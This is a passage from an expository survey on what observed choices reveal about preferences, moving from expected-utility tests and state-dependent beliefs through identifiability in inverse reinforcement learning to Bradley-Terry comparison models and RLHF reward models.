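| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 9 | 9 |

The purchases satisfy GARP, because (4, 5) would have cost 13 euros in week 1. An additive utility with separate terms can explain them. For example, an extra euro in rain might add 2 to utility when the person already has three euros and 1 when they have four, while an extra euro in dry weather always adds 1.

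Expected utility can't explain these choices. In week 1 the person could have swapped the two amounts and saved a euro, so they must think rain is the more likely state. In week 2 the swap would have cost nothing, so someone who thought rain more likely would have bought (5, 4). Echenique attributes this kind of test to Larry Epstein. The test assumes only that the person cares about how likely each amount of money is and not about the weather itself, so u need not be concave.

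In return for this restriction, the observer can learn the person's beliefs. At a smooth interior choice, the price ratio equals

μ₁u′(x₁) / (μ₂u′(x₂)).

When the person buys equal numbers of both tickets, the two values of u′ cancel, leaving only the ratio of the probabilities. If the person does this when rain tickets cost twice as much as dry ones, they must think the probability of rain is ⅔. The observer can then use other purchases to find u. If the same person buys four rain tickets and two dry ones when the prices are equal, u′(4) must be half of u′(2). With the whole demand function, the observer can determine the probabilities exactly and u up to rescaling and shifting.

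Savings reveal patience in the same way. If someone takes equal amounts today and next year when a euro next year costs 90 cents today, δ is 0.9. Exponential discounting, which assumes weights of 1, δ, δ² and so on, then predicts that they will take the same amount in the year after next if a euro in that year costs 81 cents today. If they do so at 86 cents instead, they discount the first year by 10 per cent and the second by about 4. Exponential discounting can't fit these choices, though a weighted sum with the same utility function at every date still can.

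Echenique gives an exact test for exponential discounting with a concave u. It extends the balanced-sequence test by also counting how late each payment comes. In the simplest case, someone who discounts this way takes more money at the later of two dates only if a euro costs less at that date. Echenique and coauthors have applied the test to data from experiments by Andreoni and Sprenger and by Carvalho and colleagues.

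### The same bets from different beliefs

The observer could read beliefs off the prices only because a euro was worth the same in both states. Consider two people who disagree about the weather and also value money differently:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's probability | ½ | ½ |
| Anna's utility of money | u | u |
| Ben's probability | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Ben's utility of money | ¾u | 1½u |

Multiplying each probability by the utility below it gives ½u in all four cases. Anna and Ben therefore get the same expected utility from every bundle and buy the same tickets on every budget. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but money is worth half as much to him when it rains, perhaps because he has nowhere to spend it.

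Tsakas (2023) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. A person's choices determine only the products of probability and utility, so we can replace their beliefs μ with any beliefs μ̃ that give every state a positive probability, provided we multiply the utility in each state s by μ(s)/μ̃(s). The same problem arises with savings. A person with δ = ½ and the same utility at two dates saves the same amount as a person with δ = 1 who gets half as much utility from money at the later date.

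Very different beliefs can explain the same choice. In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Assume her utility is proportional to money in each state. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, she must think he has a 10 per cent chance.

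### Whether choices can justify the assumption

State-independence is the assumption that the utility of money doesn't depend on the state. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of subjective probability, derives a unique probability for each event from a person's preferences between bets. Among his axioms is a requirement that the ranking of prizes be the same in every state, which choices can refute. Choices can also show that no common utility function exists. If the wife's utility is the square of the money when her husband is healthy and proportional to the money when he is not, she seeks risk in the first state and is indifferent to it in the second, and no rescaling turns one function into the other.

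Tsakas argues that passing such tests doesn't justify assuming state-independence. The tests show that some common function explains the choices, but not that it is the person's own. Ben passes every test that Anna passes, because her utility and beliefs also explain his choices. *Identification of misreported beliefs* likewise notes that beliefs remain unidentified even when a state-independent representation exists.

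Robert Aumann raised this problem in correspondence with Savage, who replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". There is a reasonable case for his attitude. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that attributing the wrong beliefs to someone does no harm if the aim is to predict their choices between bets, since all the candidates give the same predictions. Many theorists also treat the probability as a parameter of the model, and on that view there is no further fact about the person that it could misrepresent.

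That defence doesn't help someone who wants to use the beliefs for anything else. Tsakas gives the example of predicting whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. The defence also doesn't help researchers who study wishful thinking. They compare what people believe with what those people want to be true, so they can't start by assuming that people don't care which state occurs.

Most proposed solutions collect further data. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses hypothetical preferences, conditional on different events, to obtain both a probability and a state-dependent utility. Other methods let people influence which state occurs, or give them information and observe how their choices change.

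Tsakas's own method uses bets on a second event. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a clinical trial, and his wife doesn't know which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, the treatment gives her no reason to value money differently. Bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore reveal her beliefs without being distorted by her utility.

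Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 80 per cent if he recovered and 40 per cent if he didn't. If q is her probability that he recovers, then 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) must equal the known chance of 0.5, so q is 0.25. The chance that he both recovers and got the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. Dividing this by the 50 per cent chance of the placebo gives a 10 per cent chance that he recovers if he got the placebo. Since the placebo doesn't affect him, this is also the chance of recovery she would have assigned without the trial.

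The method replaces an implausible assumption with a more plausible one, but it still needs assumptions. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, for instance, the wife might care about the treatment even after learning whether her husband had recovered. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes refute the assumption about the treatment but can never verify it.

### When some bets are not for sale

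So far each state has had its own ticket, but ordinary assets pay out across several states in fixed proportions. Suppose there are three equally likely states and only two assets. The safe asset pays 1 euro in every state, and the risky asset pays 0, 1 or 2 euros. Someone who holds *a* units of the safe asset and *b* of the risky one gets (*a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). The middle payment is always the average of the other two, so nobody can buy the bundle (1, 5, 1). Economists call such markets incomplete.

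An observer who knows the probabilities and assumes expected utility can still recover u. Philip Dybvig and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved this in 1981 for markets with a safe asset. Polemarchakis and Selden (1984), in *On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences*, extended the result to people who also choose how much to consume today.

The observer looks at someone who holds only the safe asset and asks how much of it they would give up for a little of the risky one. The first tiny amount is worth its average payment, here 1. Each further amount is worth less because the person now bears some risk. At the start, this value falls at the rate

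−(u″(a)/u′(a)) × variance of the risky payment.

Suppose the value falls at a rate of 2/(3a) per unit when the person holds a units of the safe asset, so the rate is 1/15 at 10 units and 1/30 at 20. Dividing by the variance, which is ⅔ here, gives −u″(a)/u′(a) = 1/a. The only utilities with this property are the logarithm and versions of it made by multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant to it.

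Recovering u is harder without a safe asset. In 1979 Jerry Green, Lawrence Lau and Polemarchakis needed to know the full joint distribution of the assets' returns and to assume that u is analytic, so its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Polemarchakis and Selden show that if the person can save only through a single risky asset, consumption and savings generally don't determine the utility. They do if the person maximises expected utility and the utility is additive across the two dates.

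These successes all assume expected utility, or something close to it. Polemarchakis and Selden prove in *Incomplete Markets and the Observability of Risk Preference Properties* that when markets are incomplete, even an observer with complete knowledge of someone's demand for assets generally can't establish that the person maximises expected utility, is risk-averse or prefers more money to less.

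The two-asset market shows why. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the payments in the three states, let g = c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃. Every bundle the person can buy has g = 0, so we can add any multiple of g or g² to their utility without changing what they buy. Starting from ⅓(ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃), we get:

| Term added | What changes |
|---|---|
| g | Above ⅙ of a euro, more money in the middle state makes the person worse off |
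| g² | The person is no longer risk-averse |
| −g²/10,000 | For payments up to 20 euros the person still prefers more money and is risk-averse, but the utility is not additive |

The last case matters most because that utility isn't strange enough for the observer to dismiss. The differences would also become visible if someone began selling a ticket that pays only in the middle state. Under the original utility, the person would buy the ticket if it were cheap enough. With g added, a person who already has more than ⅙ of a euro in that state would refuse the ticket even if it were free.

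### Tastes that change

Savings raise another difficulty, because the person who makes a plan may want something different when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose someone has 12 euros to spend over three dates, at a price of one euro throughout. At the first date their utility is

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are now the amounts they consume at the three dates. They plan to consume (6, 3, 3). When the second date arrives, their utility for what is left is ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so they divide the remaining 6 euros into 4 and 2. They end up consuming (6, 4, 2).

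A second person has the unchanging utility 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃. They plan to consume (6, 4, 2) and do so. Both people always spend a half, a third and a sixth of their money at the three dates, so they consume the same amounts whenever they face the same prices and budget. An observer who sees only what they consume can't tell which of them changed their mind. Both people's purchases satisfy GARP.

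Kannai, Selden and Wei (2015), in *On Integrability and Changing Tastes*, study how much an observer can recover in such cases. They distinguish naive choosers, who plan without expecting their tastes to change, from sophisticated ones, who foresee the change and allow for it. If the chooser is sophisticated and the demand function meets some further conditions, how they divide the remaining money determines their utility at the second date. But several first-date utilities can fit the same choices, and they may rank plans differently.

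In the example, a sophisticated person would also consume (6, 4, 2). At the first date, they know that they will divide any savings two to one, so only the total weight on the two later dates affects how much they save. That total is 1, and the individual weights could be ½ and ½, ⅔ and ⅓, or any other positive pair with the same sum. With ⅔ and ⅓, the person's tastes don't change.

An observer could distinguish these possibilities by asking the person, at the first date, to state a plan or commit to one. Testing for exponential discounting wouldn't be enough, because someone with stable tastes could fail that test too. They could have the weights 3, 2 and 1, for example, which fail because the ratio between successive weights is first ⅔ and then ½.

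### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the prices and probabilities, which makes expected utility easier to test. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) studied 168 subjects who each made 50 choices. In each choice, the subject divided a budget between three accounts. Each account paid out in one of three states, which subjects knew were equally likely. Prices changed from round to round. With three accounts rather than two, the weak axiom doesn't rule out longer cycles, so the experiment can test for them separately.

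Only 16 per cent of subjects made choices that fit some increasing utility exactly, and none fit expected utility exactly. With 50 choices, a single slip can be enough to fail, so the researchers also gave each subject a score devised by Afriat. A score of 0.95 means that all the contradictions disappear if we compare each chosen bundle only with bundles that cost at most 95 per cent of the budget. These shares of subjects scored above 0.95:

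| Requirement | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Some increasing utility | 63% |
| A utility that also respects dominance | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

When states are equally likely, respecting dominance means never buying more of a costlier ticket than of a cheaper one. Anyone who bought more of the costlier one could swap the two amounts, face the same odds and have money left over.

Most criticism of expected utility has concerned a different assumption, the independence axiom. It requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble doesn't reverse the preference. In 1953 Maurice Allais described choices that violate it, and most later alternatives to expected utility relax independence while keeping a consistent ranking and dominance. But for 85 per cent of the subjects, the departures from a consistent ranking and dominance were larger than the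 further loss from requiring expected utility. The popular alternatives therefore can't explain most of these subjects' departure from expected utility. Theories that give up only transitivity can't explain it either, since every subject whose choices formed a cycle also violated the weak axiom directly.

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures the distance from expected utility in another way and finds moderate levels of rejection, given some auxiliary assumptions.

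In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when people don't know all the probabilities. They use an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, which had 154 subjects and the same 50-choice design. The subjects knew that the second state had a probability of ⅓, but they knew only that the probabilities of the first and third states added up to ⅔.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people avoid bets with unknown odds. On these budgets, such a person might make the following choices:

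| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | 11 | 13 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | 11 | 13 |

In the first row, the person buys more of the second ticket than of the first, although the first is cheaper. This makes sense only if they think the first state is less likely than the second, so its probability must be below ⅓. By the same reasoning, the second row implies that the third state's probability is below ⅓ too. The two probabilities then can't add up to ⅔, so no single belief explains both choices. An increasing utility can explain them, because neither bundle was affordable when the person chose the other.

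One such utility is

⅓u(x₂) + ⅔[αu(smaller of x₁ and x₃) + (1 − α)u(larger of x₁ and x₃)].

If α is ½, this is ordinary expected utility. If α is higher, the person gives extra weight to whichever of the two uncertain states pays less. The weight on the first state then depends on how much the third state pays, so the utility has no additive version.

Overall, the subjects were about as consistent as those who knew all the probabilities. Thirteen per cent fit some increasing utility exactly, and again none fit expected utility exactly. But relaxing the assumption of a single belief helped considerably. These shares of subjects scored above 0.9:

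| Model | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 29% |
| The formula above, with the best α for each subject | 40% |
| Any utility that respects dominance with equal probabilities | 45% |
| The better of the previous two for each subject | 50% |
| Any utility that respects dominance given only the known probabilities and treats the two uncertain states alike | 68% |

A more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler version of it, so Dembo and colleagues compared the subjects with simulated choosers who had equal beliefs but made random errors. Allowing for several beliefs improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real subjects were avoiding unknown odds rather than just making mistakes.

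The subjects differed in which assumption they broke most. For 80 of the 154, requiring expected utility worsened the fit to their choices more than requiring a consistent ranking and dominance did, while for the other 74 the reverse was true. Anyone who shifts weight towards whichever of two uncertain states is worse has no fixed pair of probabilities for an observer to recover, even if money is worth the same to them in every state.

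## Behaviour over many steps: recovering rewards from an agent's policy

The savers in the previous section divided a fixed sum between a few dates. But people often choose one step at a time, and each step changes what they can do next. For example, a driver who joins the motorway can't leave it before the next exit.

The standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process. At each step the chooser, or agent, is in a state s and picks an action a. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state s′, which depends only on s and a. A reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff of the step, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The utility of a history is

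r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

This utility is additive, with one term per step. Each term is the same function multiplied by a weight, as in discounted utility. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses such sums to rank histories that begin in the same state. If the dynamics are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum.

An action at one step affects the state at the next, so the steps can't vary independently the way bread and cheese could. This makes the reward terms harder to recover.

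### One model with two names

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm finds a good policy. But the reward for a task such as scrambling an egg is hard to write down, so the inverse method infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who can already do the task.

Economists had been working on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. Economists mainly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has changed so little, that past data can't show what a lower tax would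 do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and predicted that cutting this tax and raising the tax on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

Both fields need to explain why people don't always do the same thing in the same state. In Rust's model, each action brings a small random extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. In the machine-learning model, the agent gets a bonus for randomising. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the usual distribution for the extra payoffs and matching units, the two models lead to the same three equations:

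π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. A policy that satisfies these equations is called soft-optimal. The agent chooses the best action most often, and chooses other actions more often the closer their value is to that of the best.

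This randomness helps the observer, who can use the frequencies of a soft-optimal agent's actions to infer how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. If the agent always took the best action, its choices could be explained by a reward that is positive for the observed action and zero for any other, or by a reward that is the same everywhere.

### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

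Suppose the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the dynamics and the discount factor, and that the agent knows the dynamics too. (If it didn't, mistaken beliefs could pass for unusual rewards, as they did with bets.) Taking logs of the first equation and substituting the second gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every choice of V gives exactly one reward, and that the observed policy is soft-optimal for it. If we replace V by V − Φ, where Φ is any function of the state, the reward becomes

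r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Two rewards therefore produce the same policy exactly when they differ in this way. The function Φ is called a potential, and changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the identification result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

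Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns undetermined, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces. It also allows for actions the agent never takes in states it never reaches, where the reward could be anything.

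Take a world with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, the rewards are:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

An agent that always takes the best action goes to B and stays there. Starting in A, this plan is worth 18 under both the true reward (0 + 0.9 × 20) and the shaped one (9 + 0.9 × 10), while staying in A forever is worth 10 under both. A soft-optimal agent also behaves identically under the two rewards, moving from A 59 per cent of the time and staying in B 97 per cent of the time.

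Each history that starts in A has the same total under both rewards. Each history that starts in B has a total 10 lower under the shaped reward, but this affects no decision because the agent can't choose where it starts. The two rewards therefore split the same utility into different terms. Lensberg's utility couldn't be split differently in this way because his observer could vary one good while holding the others fixed.

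The terms still matter if we read them as a description of the agent's tastes. Under the true reward, the agent likes B better than A, but under the shaped reward it likes staying in either place equally and enjoys the journey to B. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler version of the problem, in which someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A.

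### When moving stops working

Now suppose the road out of A is blocked, so an agent that tries to move ends up back in A. The true reward is 1 for staying and 0 for trying to move, so the best policy is to stay. But the shaped reward is 9 for each attempt to move, so the best policy under it is to keep trying forever.

A third reward also fits the original behaviour. It is log π(a|s), which we get by setting V to zero everywhere. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits. The following table shows how often each reward predicts that a soft-optimal agent in A will try to move:

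| Reward | Road open | Road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| True | 59% | 27% |
| Shaped | 59% | 99.97% |
| log π | 59% | 59% |

The shaped reward assigns value to the attempt because attempts used to lead to B. The third reward represents the agent's foresight as a taste for moving, so it predicts that the agent will behave as it did before the change.

The observer could have made the reward depend on the next state as well, giving the 9 only on arrival in B. The shaped reward would then have led to the right choice, since a failed attempt would earn nothing. But when every attempt succeeded, the observer could not tell whether the agent was being rewarded for trying to reach B or for reaching it.

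If the road stays open, these differences are often harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward fitting the behaviour gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. For example, under the true reward, an agent in B gets 20 from staying there forever and 9 from moving to A and staying there. Under the shaped reward the values are 10 and −1, so the difference is 11 in both cases.

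### Fixing one payoff in each state

Economists usually choose among the possible rewards by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in each state, called the anchor action. For Rust's buses, this was replacing the engine. In the two-state world, suppose the observer knows that moving pays 0. The reward equation for moving then gives

V(A) = 0.9V(B) − log 0.587 and V(B) = 0.9V(A) − log 0.034.

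The solution is about 18.84 for A and 20.34 for B. Substituting these values into the reward equation for staying gives the correct rewards, 1 in A and 2 in B. The method works for any number of states because each value depends on discounted future values, so the system has only one solution.

An observer could equally have assumed that staying has a reward of 0, since it looks like doing nothing. They would then infer a reward of 8 for moving from A to B and −11 for moving back. These rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they imply that the agent will keep trying the blocked road.

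Any anchor is harmless for describing current behaviour, but a wrong one can make predictions badly wrong when the environment changes. This may explain why economists describe the anchoring assumption so differently. Kang calls it a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

Some settings provide a credible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always quit, and Lee and colleagues assume that quitting gives a reader zero reward, both immediately and later.

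*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the method to cases where the observer knows a weighted average of the actions' payoffs in each state instead of the payoff of a single action. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under their doctors' usual decisions could supply this average, even if nobody knows the payoff of any particular treatment.

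### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. A potential Φ can then go undetected only if γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and therefore the expected potential of the next state, is the same for every action in a state. If only constant potentials meet this condition, then by Kang's theorem behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to an added constant.

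The condition can fail even when the agent has plenty of choice. A chess knight lands on the opposite colour with every move. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward on every white square and subtract 10 on every black one without changing what the knight does. Whichever moves it makes, the discounted changes cancel in pairs if it starts on white (9, then 0.9 × −10 = −9, and so on) and add up to −10 if it starts on black.

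For deterministic dynamics, Kang checks for this problem by linking two states whenever the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If the links connect all the states, and the agent can enter every state from somewhere, only constant potentials go undetected. For the knight, the links only connect squares of the same colour.

In the two-state world the condition holds, but the assumption is false because staying and moving give different rewards. The observer can discover this. If the reward depended only on the state, the agent would care only about where it ended up, so the odds of going to B rather than A would be the same from either state. The actual odds are about 1.4 to 1 from A and 29 to 1 from B, so no state-only reward fits.

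In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built this approach into a learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They designed it to learn a reward and a potential separately, to try to carry only the reward over to a new environment. In one test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A method that had only learned to imitate the original gait failed completely, while an agent trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the method's guarantee needs deterministic dynamics, a state-only reward, perfectly successful training and the links between states. If the dynamics are random instead, expected next-state potentials must also vary enough between actions to rule out every non-constant potential.

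### Several environments or discount rates

The observer could also watch the agent in more than one environment. Suppose they see the two-state agent before and after the road is blocked. With the road blocked, staying and trying to move both lead back to A, so the future is the same either way. The agent stays 73 per cent of the time, which means the reward for staying is log(0.73/0.27) = 1 higher than the reward for moving.

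With the road open, the agent nevertheless moves 59 per cent of the time. To outweigh the advantage of staying and produce this frequency, the value of B must exceed the value of A by 1.50, which matches the values found with the anchor. This gap determines every reward up to a common constant, without any assumption about the reward for any action.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works for any two environments that are different enough, as long as the agent has the same reward in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a condition a computer can check. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the transition probability matrices for action a in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors. For each action, place I − γ₁T¹ₐ next to I − γ₂T²ₐ, where I is the identity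 matrix, and stack the results for all actions. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the open and blocked roads, the rank is 3, as required.

When the dynamics are estimated, a small error can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter condition with a margin for error.

Two agents with different discount factors can be enough to identify the reward, even in a single environment. This requires the same condition as identifying a state-only reward from one agent, which holds in the two-state world but not on the knight's chessboard.

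A deadline can help in a similar way. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider except any final payoff, which the observer must know. The observer can then use the agent's choices to compare the immediate rewards of actions within each state, but not between states. Earlier choices also depend on which states come next, so they can allow the observer to compare rewards between states. Cao and colleagues show that watching the agent plan over d + 1 steps is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every other state is at most d steps away. In the two-state world, that means two steps.

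This argument assumes that the reward is the same at every step. If the reward can change over time, each step adds its own unknown potential. For this case, Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes the fewest times while still explaining the behaviour. Their algorithm finds it exactly in polynomial time, but someone's tastes may have changed more often than this minimum.

Some rewards cannot be recovered, however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A farmer may much prefer sunny days, but if nothing they do affects the weather, adding any amount to the reward on sunny days does not change their decisions.

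The discount factor is usually unknown too, and Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour doesn't identify it without further assumptions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) identifies it by restricting the shape of the payoff function. Another method assumes that something, such as a price rise announced for next year, affects future payoffs but not today's, and infers the discount factor from how strongly people respond to it today. For people who also give extra weight to the present, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two such restrictions, because there are two discount parameters to find.

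### Good predictions without the exact reward

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that all rewards that fit the observed agents' behaviour give the right policy in the new environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

One experiment used a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent around. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward is never identified. Once four agents had been observed in different winds, observing more did not narrow the possible rewards any further. A reward that fitted all four led to the right policy for a new wind pattern.

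The environment the observer starts with also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of cells in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, because even unlimited feedback in the second grid leaves the reward ambiguous.

Real applications rarely test these conditions. The largest one Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But matching the routes drivers already take doesn't show that the reward would predict their response to a new toll. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review work on routes and daily travel and find limited evidence from interventions and from transfers between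 road networks.

### When no per-step reward fits

So far we have assumed that the agent's preferences come from a sum of rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports that this holds exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. The saver with weights of 3, 2 and 1 violates it because an extra step reduces the difference first by a third and then by a half, so no single γ fits both.

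Preferences that depend on the past violate additive separability. Suppose a delivery robot goes through a corridor to either an office or a charging station. Its owner wants it to go to the office if it has picked up coffee, and to the charging station if it hasn't. If the state records only that the robot is in the corridor, no reward function can express this preference. Whatever happened earlier adds the same amount to the value of both destinations, so it can't reverse their order.

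We can solve this by making "carrying coffee" part of the state. This always works if we add enough information to the state. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes the whole history so far in the state and defines each step's reward as the change in the history's value. The rewards then add up to the value of the complete history, whatever that value is.

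Assuming a per-step reward therefore rules out little behaviour until the observer specifies what counts as a state. If the state includes the whole history, no state occurs twice, and the observer can't infer anything about the next choice from the last one without further assumptions. Adding variety to the description of a meal plan raised the same problem.

Reward machines are a compromise that adds a small memory to the state. The robot's memory needs only two settings, with coffee and without. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer both the memory and the rewards from behaviour. Several machines can explain the same policy, so the method searches for one with the fewest settings.

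Other researchers start from preferences over whole histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows someone to value the same plan differently after a traumatic experience than after an elating one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how AI systems could learn human values from feedback, gives each history a single value without assuming that this value splits into rewards for separate steps.

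## Noisy comparisons: what ratings used to train AI systems identify

Debreu's observer could count on accurate answers, but real people often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Chen and Liu (2026) report in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* that choices between gambles are consistent only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. This inconsistency helps an observer judge how close two options are in utility, as the agents' randomness did in the last section. Developers of AI systems rely on this when they ask people which of two answers is better.

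### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of such data gives each option i a score rᵢ. The probability that someone prefers i to j is

P = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)),

which depends only on the difference between the scores. Solving for the difference gives

rᵢ − rⱼ = log(P / (1 − P)).

If people prefer i to j 73.1 per cent of the time, the difference is log(0.731/0.269), or 1.

Random utility theory offers one justification for the formula. It assumes that each time a person looks at an option, they perceive its score plus a random error, and that they choose whichever option seems better. Chen and Liu note that independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to a normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails, lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. Normal errors lead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model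 instead.

Suppose people compare each of three answers with the same reference answer. The table gives each answer's lead over the reference, measured in units of A's lead:

| Answer | Preferred to the reference | Lead with logistic noise | Lead with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 88.1% | 2 | 1.9 |
| C | 95.3% | 3 | 2.7 |

If the noise is logistic, C is as far above B in utility as B is above A. If the noise is normal, the same choice frequencies imply that the gap between B and C is smaller than the gap between A and B, so the cardinal scale comes from the assumption about errors.

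Comparing C and B directly would help, because logistic noise predicts that people prefer C 73.1 per cent of the time and normal noise predicts 68.8 per cent. The observer would need several hundred responses to that question to distinguish the two, and would still have to assume that errors are equally large for every pair. If the size of the errors can vary freely between pairs, any scores that put the answers in the right order can fit.

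The size of the errors also sets the unit, since doubling all the scores and all the errors leaves the frequencies unchanged. Chen and Liu, who study choices between gambles, instead fix the unit by setting the utility of the worst payment to 0 and that of the best to 1. They estimate the utility function and the size of the errors together, assuming that the noise is logistic and that utility is increasing, concave and not too steep. With suitably chosen gambles, their estimates approach the true utility as the number of choices grows.

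Someone who never erred would prefer A, B and C to the reference every time, so their choices would reveal only a ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can identify more than noiseless ones, but they stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. There is no need to assume that form. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model in which the quality of each answer is itself uncertain.

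### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the Bradley-Terry model to language models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to give answers that scored highly.

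As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training the reward model means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)),

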